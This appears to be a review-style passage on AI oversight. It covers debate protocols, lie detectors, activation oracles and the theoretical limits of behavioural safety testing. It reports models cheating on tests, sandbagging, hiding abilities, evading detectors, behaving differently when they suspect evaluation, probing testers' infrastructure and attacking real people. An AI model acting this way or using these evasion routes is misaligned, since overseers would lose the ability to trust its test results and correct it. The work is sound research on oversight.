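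This helps only with faults that the judge can understand. Suppose a model has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge notices 0.1% of the time if the model stays silent, but misunderstands the explanation and marks it wrong 5% of the time if the model confesses. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model earns more reward on average by staying silent. A larger reward for revealing serious faults could reverse this, but only if the judge understands the confession often enough. OpenAI also reports that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead, so the tests provide little evidence about a model that is trying to hide something.

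### Lie detectors and models that read activations

The overseer could also train a lie detector. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from open models, including false answers given under pressure and deliberately poor performance. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful answer, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning raised this figure from 60% to 95% for the kinds of lie in the training data, but the figure stayed between 70% and 75% for new kinds. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 98% or 99% with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

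Some of those apparent lies may not have been lies. In one setting, models chose an answer because it had a star next to it, then justified the choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause. A reporter can't learn to reveal a fact it has no access to. Smith, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) have argued that evaluating a deception detector requires clear examples of deception, and that some misleading behaviour is more like a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that models trained to lie often show little evidence of believing the opposite of what they say. They built 13 test models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning.

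Using a lie detector as a training signal can also teach a model to evade the detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), one training method produced models that evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when training kept the models close enough to the original.

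Activation oracles are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on a model trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle revealed both the game and the word, "tree". Training on a wider range of tasks consistently improved the oracles, including on questions unlike those in training.

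An oracle can answer correctly without having read the other model's knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may use the activations to reconstruct the surrounding text and then answer from that text. In the vault, that would be like reconstructing the video and reporting what it appears to show. Such an oracle would pass every test in which the text gives away the answer, but fail when the model knew something the text didn't reveal.

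## Debate between two models before a weaker judge

An overseer who can't check a model's answer can reward a second model for attacking it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models through a zero-sum game of this kind in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debate.

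A judge who reads only one model's argument may be unable to tell an expert from a skilled liar, because both can write convincingly. The point a second model chooses to contest gives the judge another signal. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they think researchers need to test in each setting.

### How one verdict can settle a large question

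Suppose the question is how many primes there are between 1 and 1,024. The answer is 172, but Alice says 173. The judge has time to test whether one number is prime, but not a thousand. Irving and colleagues describe a procedure in which Alice must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If she says 97, which is correct, she is committed to 76 in the upper half, where there are only 75. Her opponent, Bob, contests the upper half, Alice splits it again, and so on. After ten splits, they are down to a single number that Alice has had to count as prime, perhaps 1,001. The judge finds that it equals 7 × 11 × 13, and Bob wins.

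The judge's one-bit verdict settles the whole count because at least one half of a false total must also be false. Bob's ten choices narrow 1,024 numbers down to one. If Alice had instead handed over a full list with one false entry, a judge who checked an entry at random would have had about a one in a thousand chance of catching her. The method requires something the judge can check at the end. As Irving and colleagues note, two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

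Complexity theory offers a measure of how far this can go. A judge works in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, and the questions such a judge can answer alone form the class P. If one model can supply a proof for the judge to check, the range widens to NP. Finding the factors of a huge number may be very hard, for example, but checking them takes one multiplication. With two models, the judge can also settle claims of the form

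∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that Alice can make a statement x about the question q that the judge, H, will accept whatever Bob replies (y). Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for debates between real models.

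Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a calculation has a million elementary logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes 20 bits, and then three more bits for the step's two inputs and Alice's result. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

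They also use observational equivalence to prove that the judge can't decide correctly with much less. Suppose two cases differ in one fact but have opposite right answers, and Alice argues as an honest debater would in one case while Bob does so in the other. The transcript they produce could occur in either case, so a judge who doesn't read that fact must give the same verdict in both and be wrong in one. If the answer can depend on any of n facts, the judge needs roughly log₂ n bits to be able to reach whichever one matters.

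### Two experts with different biases

A second adviser may help even if the judge can't check anything. Economists call advice "cheap talk" when it is free to give and nobody can verify it. One biased adviser typically won't reveal everything, but Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that full disclosure is generally possible with two advisers, however large their biases, when the question has more than one dimension. Here, counting unknowns and independent readings gives an exact condition for the method to work.

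Suppose an overseer must decide how many hours to spend testing each of two programs. Experts A and B know that the right amounts are 5 and 3, but the overseer doesn't. A wants 2 extra hours for the first program, so A's ideal is (7, 3). B wants an extra hour for each, so B's ideal is (6, 4). Each wants the decision to be as close to their ideal as possible. The overseer asks A only for the total number of hours and B only for the hours on the first program. If both answer honestly, A says 8 and B says 5, so the overseer chooses (5, 3).

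Neither expert can gain by lying if the other is honest. If A says 9, the extra hour goes to the second program, because B's answer fixes the first at 5. The decision becomes (5, 4), and its squared distance from A's ideal rises from 4 to 5. If B says 6, the first program gains an hour but the second loses one, because A's answer fixes the total. The squared distance from B's ideal rises from 2 to 4.

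A's answer moves the decision only along the direction (0, 1), which is at right angles to A's bias of (2, 0). B's answer moves it only along (1, −1), at right angles to B's bias of (1, 1). Each expert therefore moves the decision only along the one direction in which they have no bias, and this would still be true if the biases were a hundred times larger. Movements along these two directions can be combined to reach any possible decision.

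If B's bias were (1, 0) or (−3, 0), parallel to A's, both experts would be unbiased only about the second program, and the overseer could rely on neither about the first. There would still be two experts for two unknowns, so the order condition would hold, but the rank would be one. Two copies of the same model would probably have this problem, because they are likely to share a bias.

Full disclosure is sometimes possible even when both experts are biased in the same direction. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that if both experts want more hours, the overseer can believe the lower report, so neither gains by overstating alone, though they can gain by overstating together. Battaglini (1999), a working version of the later paper, shows that such arrangements fail on one-dimensional questions if experts occasionally make mistakes.

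### Limits on what the experts reveal

The overseer must know the direction of each expert's bias, but not its size. If A secretly wanted an extra hour for the second program as well, A would report a total of 9 and get it.

The experts also have to answer at the same time. If B hears A's answer first, A can say 10. B's best reply is then 6, and the decision is (6, 4), which both prefer to the truth. In the 1999 version, Battaglini shows that answering in turn is safe if the two biases are at right angles.

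Secret agreements are less dangerous when the experts answer simultaneously. A and B would both prefer (6.5, 3.5) to (5, 3), but if they agreed to aim for it, either could do better by breaking the agreement. Battaglini proves that no such agreement is stable when preferences depend on squared distance, as they do here. This protection would fail if the experts could bind themselves to the agreement.

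Limits on the possible answers cause more trouble. In an example from Ambrus and Takahashi, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One analyst favours education and the other the military, so the policymaker asks each about the item the other favours. They might recommend 60% for education and 70% for the military. Those shares add up to more than the whole budget, so at least one analyst must be lying, but the policymaker can't tell which. Giving everything to healthcare would punish both, although it would be a strange conclusion to draw from their reports.

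Some problems have no outcome that punishes both experts. If the possible answers fill a disc of radius 1 and the biases point in different directions, full disclosure is possible only if neither bias is longer than 1. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full disclosure is impossible, however small the biases are, if it must also survive small errors in what the experts observe. Lu (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* for one-dimensional questions, where disclosure remains partial even if the range of possible answers is very large.

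Debaters who compete for a single verdict have exactly opposite interests, so their biases are parallel and Battaglini's method doesn't work on them. Debate has to rely on the judge's final check instead.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The final check helps only if the honest debater can lead the judge to the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what the paper called an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

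RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be very hard to factor, illustrates the idea. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can only guess which, whereas Bob won the prime-counting game because he knew which half was wrong. Almost every piece of the range that the judge examines will contain no factor.

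An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. A correct argument may also have a huge number of steps and depend on every one of them, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains a mistake. Either way, the judge sees one debater who trusts the argument and another who says it has a flaw but can't locate it. Suppose the argument has a million steps, and in the dishonest case exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will find no errors 99.99% of the time in the dishonest case and 100% of the time in the honest one.

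Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example to cause trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that type. They found no similar way to recognize the dishonest physics arguments. Honest physics arguments also had dozens of steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to reach the right verdict.

A judge with time to read every step would find the flaw, so the underlying obstacle is computation. For a judge with limited time, the effect is much the same as non-identification. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust debate only for problems in a class called MA, where one model writes out a proof and the judge checks it with the help of random sampling. A second debater then adds far less than the PSPACE result suggested.

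### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making Alice spell out everything:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check.
2. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, or accepts the argument.
3. The judge checks only the step that Bob named.

An honest Bob can find any error by going through the argument himself, which takes about as much work as producing it. An honest Alice wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because her argument has no false step for the opponent to name. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

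Because people disagree, the full protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she wants to exclude a study as flawed. She must estimate the share of human raters who would call it flawed, say 75%. The debaters then use a random number to exclude the study with 75% probability. Each supplies part of the number so that neither controls the result. Bob can stop the debate here if he thinks the estimate is wrong. The judge then asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

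Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a limit, K, on their combined effect. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kε. With errors of 0.1 percentage points, that probability could change by up to 0.2 points if K = 2, but could reverse completely if K = 1,000. The number of human judgements grows with K², and even when K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgement for one disputed step.

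The protocol also requires debaters who can predict human judgements accurately, and an argument short enough to write out in full. A model that reached its answer in some other way may have no such argument. It is an open question what happens if people are systematically wrong about some of the steps.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

A later protocol removes the need to write out everything, and also relieves Bob of having to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Alice and Bob different jobs:

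1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if these imply that his earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. At the last level, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

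Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth on average, using a limited amount of computing relative to hers.

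An honest argument also has to survive Bob's doubts, which requires two assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable. Stability with factor ρ means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because if each has a 10% chance of being wrong, it could be that one of them is always wrong.

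The protocol rejects arguments that aren't stable enough, even correct ones. It can't distinguish honest unstable arguments from obfuscated ones, so the ambiguity Barnes and Christiano found remains, but it now counts against Alice. To win, she needs to find only one stable argument for the right answer.

The guarantees involve small rewards and a lot of computing. With ρ = 4 and an argument three levels deep, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/256, while the last round can give a reward of up to 1. An Alice who is right half the time can get at most about half as much, so the overseer can tell from the average reward whether training has worked, but only by measuring it very precisely. The amount of computing Bob needs includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The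 main theorem in the original version contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability to the one above.

### How well judges use the arguments

Theorems about debate concern identification, because they establish when the honest side can win before a judge who checks correctly. Experiments with judges also involve persuasion, since a judge may have all the evidence needed and still side with a convincing liar. Irving and colleagues worried that people might keep a false belief whatever the honest debater said.

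The experiment in "AI safety via debate" mainly tested identification. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won for 88.9% of the images, even against the most effective lie. It won for 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a particular digit in advance.

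The debaters couldn't fake a pixel, but the rules let them reveal only bright ones. An honest debater therefore couldn't show the judge the dark gap that distinguishes a 5 from an 8, so passing off a 5 as an 8 was one of the easiest lies.

Later studies used short stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't see, or saw only briefly. Their results conflicted. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that a 2023 study found a benefit and attributed it to longer debates, a judge with no access to the story, and the judge's freedom to ask questions. The 2024 paper also found that training debaters against each other made judges more accurate. A gain in this setting shows that debate can bring out information the judge lacks. It is weaker evidence that debate helps a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

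*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies those cases using problems with verifiable answers. It compares debate with showing the judge only the answer, and with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. It reports that debate helps weak judges, whereas earlier work on mathematics, coding and logic found a smaller advantage over consultancy than in the story experiments. It also warns that consultancy can be an artificially weak comparison, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse.

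Judges may also have known the answer before the debate began, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) controls for their prior beliefs. People improved after reading a debate, but most of the weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, cutting its errors by more than a third. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if debate had no effect. Both judges read arguments and returned verdicts under similar rules, so the theorems alone can't explain why one improved and the other apparently got worse.

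A very weak judge may do better if the two models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreements step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but reduced them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to verify a consensus than to decide between sophisticated opponents, while stronger judges can learn from the conflict. These results come from one pair of models, because judges of different strengths performed about equally well with the other pair. Cooperation also gives up the signal debate was meant to add, since two models that make the same mistake will agree on it and leave the judge no dispute to examine.

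## What behavioural tests can establish about a model that may react to them

Most safety testing is simpler than debate. An auditor gives a model many tasks, grades what it does and uses the results to predict how it will behave in use. This prediction is difficult even when the model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere, because the tests may miss rare situations.

### Counting tests for a rare situation

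Suppose a model misbehaves only in a situation that makes up a fraction ε of its tasks. If an auditor picks m tasks at random, the chance that none of them includes the situation is (1 − ε)ᵐ. For ε = 1/10,000, a thousand tests would miss it about 90% of the time. The auditor would need 10,000 tests on average to encounter it once, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. A model that handles a million tasks a day would encounter it about 100 times a day.

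An auditor can use the same formula to interpret a clean result. If m random tests find no misbehaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/m. After a thousand clean tests, the rate could therefore still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day for the same model.

More tests shrink this error, as long as the tests contain the same mix of situations as real use. They often don't. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test mostly in good weather and sell to somebody who lives in a snowy region. Srivastava uses the word "trigger" for the situation in which a model misbehaves, and proves limits on how accurately an auditor can estimate the harm it will do in use. The limits depend on four quantities:

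- m is the number of tests.
- ε is the share of tests that contain the trigger.
- δ is the share of real tasks that contain it.
- L is how much worse the model's average result is with the trigger than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The auditor has to estimate the average harm in use without knowing whether the model is safe or has a trigger. If the auditor picks tests at random, the expected error for at least one of these two models satisfies

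error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

When ε = 1/10,000, δ = 20% and L = 1, the safe model never fails in use, and the other fails 20% of the time. If the auditor runs a thousand tests, there is a 90% probability that none contains the trigger. Both models then give the same results, so the auditor has to give both the same estimate. Any such estimate is wrong by at least 10 percentage points on average across the two models. An estimate of 5%, for example, is wrong by 5 points for the safe model and by 15 for the other. Multiplying the 10-point average by 90% gives an expected error of at least 9 points. Srivastava's formula gives a lower bound of 4.5 points because one step of the proof is looser than necessary.

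If ε is zero, the limit stays the same however large m is. The auditor then has a non-identification problem, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

An auditor can also choose each test in the light of earlier answers. To show that this need not help, Srivastava constructs models whose triggers follow no pattern, so every question has the same chance ε of containing one, however the auditor picks it. The limit becomes

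error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε).

For the same thousand tests, the minimum error is only about 0.002 percentage points, because a trigger without a pattern is, on average, as rare in use as in tests. The unsafe model therefore fails in only 0.01% of real tasks, and the minimum error is still more than a fifth of that rate. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone with secret information could make every real task contain a trigger that no auditor with realistic computing power would find.

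These are worst cases, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that ordinary training produces such models. Many real faults follow a pattern. An auditor who finds that a model gives dangerous advice about one medicine will naturally ask about similar ones.

### When the model can react

Santos-Grueiro defines an agent as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on information correlated with being tested. The agent doesn't need to be sure that it is in a test, or even to have the concept of one. It might rely by accident on a format that appears mostly in tests, or it might behave differently in tests because doing so serves a goal, and both can produce the same test results.

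Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

1. The auditor observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The possible agents include some that can act on cues about testing.
3. Two of the possible agents behave identically in everything the auditor observes and differently elsewhere.

The auditor therefore cannot determine from any result of those tests which of the two agents they have. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. The theorem follows almost directly from the third assumption, so it is hard to dispute once somebody accepts that assumption. People can still dispute whether training is likely to produce such a pair, and whether the auditor could add a test on which the two would differ.

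A simulation illustrates both points. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails around a bridge, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes a safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A third agent that can't find its way without guardrails would also do well in the tests, but it has no other goal and would need a different remedy.

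Removing the guardrails from a few test layouts would have exposed the shortcut. The theorem applies to a fixed set of tests, but an auditor who can vary the cue has another lever. This is harder with a language model because nobody has a list of the cues it might use.

The quality of the cues limits how much behaviour can change. Let V be the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any kind of behaviour, and let I be the information that the agent's observations carry about which of the two it is in, measured in natural units. Santos-Grueiro shows that, if tests and real use are equally likely,

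V ≤ √(2I).

If a cue is right 60% of the time, I is about 0.02, so V is at most 20 percentage points. An agent that misbehaves whenever this cue indicates real use will do so in 60% of real tasks but also in 40% of tests, where the auditor is very likely to notice it. However the agent uses the cue, its rate of misbehaviour in tests is at least two thirds of its rate in use. With a cue that is right 99% of the time, the rate in tests can be as low as 1/99 of the rate in use. This is the reason to hide tests from the agent, as Chen and colleagues proposed.

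Santos-Grueiro's conclusion still allows behavioural tests to be useful. They can find specific faults, measure how well good behaviour survives known changes to the prompt, and put an upper limit on how often a fault occurs under the tested conditions.

### A floor without a ceiling

Developers often want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) examines whether tests can show this. It compares the distinctions a model can draw with those its evaluator can draw.

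Imagine eight shades of grey, numbered 1 to 8. The evaluator can only tell apart the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The evaluator shows the model a shade and asks for one that matches. Mahran calls this an echo test. Consider three models:

| Model | Groups it can tell apart | Result of the echo test |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper | All eight shades | Can pass |
| Equal | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | Can pass |
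| Coarser | 1–2, 3–6, 7–8 | Must fail on 3 or 5 |

The coarser model can't distinguish 3 from 5, so it gives the same reply to both. The evaluator can tell them apart, so at least one of the replies is wrong. The sharper model can ignore the finer distinctions it detects and return any shade from the right pair, and then nothing in its replies distinguishes it from the equal model.

A pass on every shade therefore shows that the model draws at least the evaluator's distinctions, though it may draw finer ones. A failure shows that the model lacks a distinction only if the model was cooperating, since a model that can draw the distinction could fail on purpose. Mahran proves that no other test the evaluator can grade reveals more about a model's distinctions than the echo test.

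Harder questions and better prompts can draw more out of the model, but they do not improve the evaluator's ability to tell behaviours apart. A more discerning evaluator can raise the lower bound on the model's ability and can catch a flawed imitation of a weaker model. However, no evaluator that sees only behaviour, however discerning, can detect an exact imitation. The agent with an ability of 80 that copied the scores of an agent with an ability of 60 was a simple example.

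Mahran's results concern distinctions, which are necessary but not sufficient for a skill. A program that copies its input passes the echo test perfectly but may be incompetent at everything else. The theorem also proves only that a perfect imitation of the weaker model exists. To produce one, a model would have to know how the weaker model behaves and be able to reproduce that behaviour.

Tests can fail to establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities even when nobody suspects the model of concealing them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR couldn't establish an upper limit with these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement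 on more than the scores, including trends from earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

### Why a simple detector accuses the wrong models

An auditor cannot reliably catch concealment by flagging every model that fails a test it would be expected to pass. In the example with grey shades, this rule flags the coarser model, which answered honestly, and clears the sharper model that is posing as the evaluator's equal. Mahran proves that whenever the evaluator tests every case, the rule flags every honest model that lacks one of the evaluator's distinctions, and no model that successfully poses as an equal.

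The rule will catch some models that conceal an ability, because they make mistakes or pose as weaker than the evaluator, and this can make the rule look better than it is. Suppose 100 models have low scores and 5 of them are hiding an ability. If a detector flags 80 of the 100, including 4 of the 5, it catches most of the concealing models, but only 5% of its flags are correct, which is no better than picking low-scoring models at random. Mahran therefore recommends testing every detector on genuinely weak models with the same scores as the concealing ones.

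Behaviour alone can't prove concealment, because an honest model could in principle behave the same way. To infer concealment, the auditor has to assume something about honest models, such as which mistakes a weak one usually makes. If a model solves difficult equations but fails at simple addition, most auditors would be suspicious, but only because they believe honest models rarely have this pattern of skills.

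### Models that change after the audit

Fairness auditors face a related problem when a company can replace its model after the audit. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot and colleagues studied audits of demographic parity, a common fairness measure that compares how often two groups of people get a favourable decision. In their setting, the company may later switch to any model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They proved that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions estimates demographic parity better than asking about randomly chosen people.

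Counting unknowns shows why flexibility matters. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. The auditor asks about 100 in each and finds that the lender approves half of them. If the lender can decide each case separately, every applicant is a separate unknown, and the audit doesn't constrain the other 900 decisions in each group. The true approval rate in either group could then be anywhere from 5% to 95%, so the true gap could be as large as 90 percentage points even though the measured gap is zero.

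Now suppose everyone knows that the lender approves all applicants above a single cut-off on a credit score with 1,024 possible values. The cut-off is the only unknown, and ten questions can find it if each one halves the remaining range. The lender couldn't move the cut-off afterwards without contradicting one of its answers. Godinot and colleagues confirmed in experiments that models with a larger capacity to fit data are harder to audit in this way.

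Large language models are at the difficult end of this range. Unlike the lender, an evaluation-aware model doesn't have to change after the audit, because it can already contain both kinds of behaviour. Checking that the developer has released the same model that the auditor tested would prevent the lender's switch, but it would not prevent such a model from behaving differently after the audit.

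### Evidence from current models

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research organisation, tests models before release. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

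When a model suspects a test in most cases, its overall rate of misbehaviour is compatible with very different rates when it suspects nothing. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 96% of cases and misbehaves in 2% of all cases. If suspicion has no effect, it also misbehaves in 2% of the cases where it suspects nothing. If it never misbehaves while suspicious, it misbehaves in half of the remaining 4%. The overall rate alone can't determine the two separate rates. An auditor could look at the unsuspicious cases separately, but there are few of them, they may involve unusual tasks, and a model can treat something as a test without writing that it does.

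Anthropic has measured how often its models' awareness of being tested seems to affect what they do. For each audit transcript, a tool-assisted investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The evidence was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that these figures measure how common the effect is, but not its size or whether it makes behaviour better or worse.

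Experiments can test how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing that awareness directly. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that reducing awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour and increasing it led to less, so awareness made the models in those experiments look safer. The size of the effect may differ in newer models, so an auditor would have to measure it again for each one.

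METR's review of Anthropic's safety case shows how these limits affect a real decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to act harmfully without detection), but acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more widespread, than Anthropic believes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

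An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and behavioural tests don't provide one unless the model cooperates. Trends from earlier models can help, because a sudden hidden jump in ability would be surprising. However, those trends rely on earlier test scores, so the argument assumes that earlier models weren't hiding much ability either. This may well be true, but the scores can't confirm it.

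The review was itself an audit with limited access, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

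### Faults that tests do find

Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that all these limits concern tests that find no misbehaviour. When a model misbehaves in a test, the auditor learns something definite, and current models misbehave in tests quite often. UK AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. One model, given a cybersecurity task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. UK AISI describes its cheating counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

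Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave well either. During another UK AISI evaluation, in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

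Concealment in experiments is also far from perfect. Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuned model followed its hidden rule every time when prompts used the exact signals from its training. Across 2,880 prompts with reworded signals, the model chose the right behaviour in only 15.9% of cases, and two thirds of its outputs lacked the required format. An auditor who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong, but might not have been able to tell what it was.

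Mahran reviews several experiments on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In one, researchers asked models to sandbag while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. The monitor approved 2% to 6% of the successful attempts when the models didn't know about it and 16% to 36% when they did, so it still caught most of them. Most models also became worse at sandbagging when they tried to hide it. In other experiments, researchers trained models to hide abilities. Better prompts recovered these abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training recovered them from one of the models.

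These results make perfect concealment look unlikely in the models researchers studied, most of which were following instructions or simple training to hide something. They are weaker evidence about a more capable model that developed the behaviour during its own training, and auditors can't calculate how often concealment succeeds because they can't count the cases nobody has discovered.

Developers also respond to the faults that tests reveal, usually by training the next model to avoid them. If that model then does better on similar tests, it may have improved, or it may have become better at recognising the tests. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or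 because the models were aware of being evaluated. Either would produce a better score, so running the same tests again would not settle the disagreement.

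## Audit signals that the tested system does not control

When two explanations of a model's behaviour predict the same test scores, an auditor needs other evidence to tell them apart. That evidence could come from the model's internal activity, its behaviour after its weights are altered, its training data, or records kept by other systems. It is most useful when the model can't influence it.

### When another monitor adds information

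Mahran proves that a new monitor lets an auditor distinguish more situations only if it separates at least one pair that no existing monitor separates. Suppose a company tells an agent to write a program without using the internet. Automatic tests check the program, a reviewer runs it and reports whether it works, and a log records network connections.

| What the agent did | Tests | Reviewer | Network log |
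|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote working code itself | Works | Works | No connection |
| Copied working code | Works | Works | Connection |
| Wrote faulty code itself | Fails | Fails | No connection |
| Copied faulty code | Fails | Fails | Connection |

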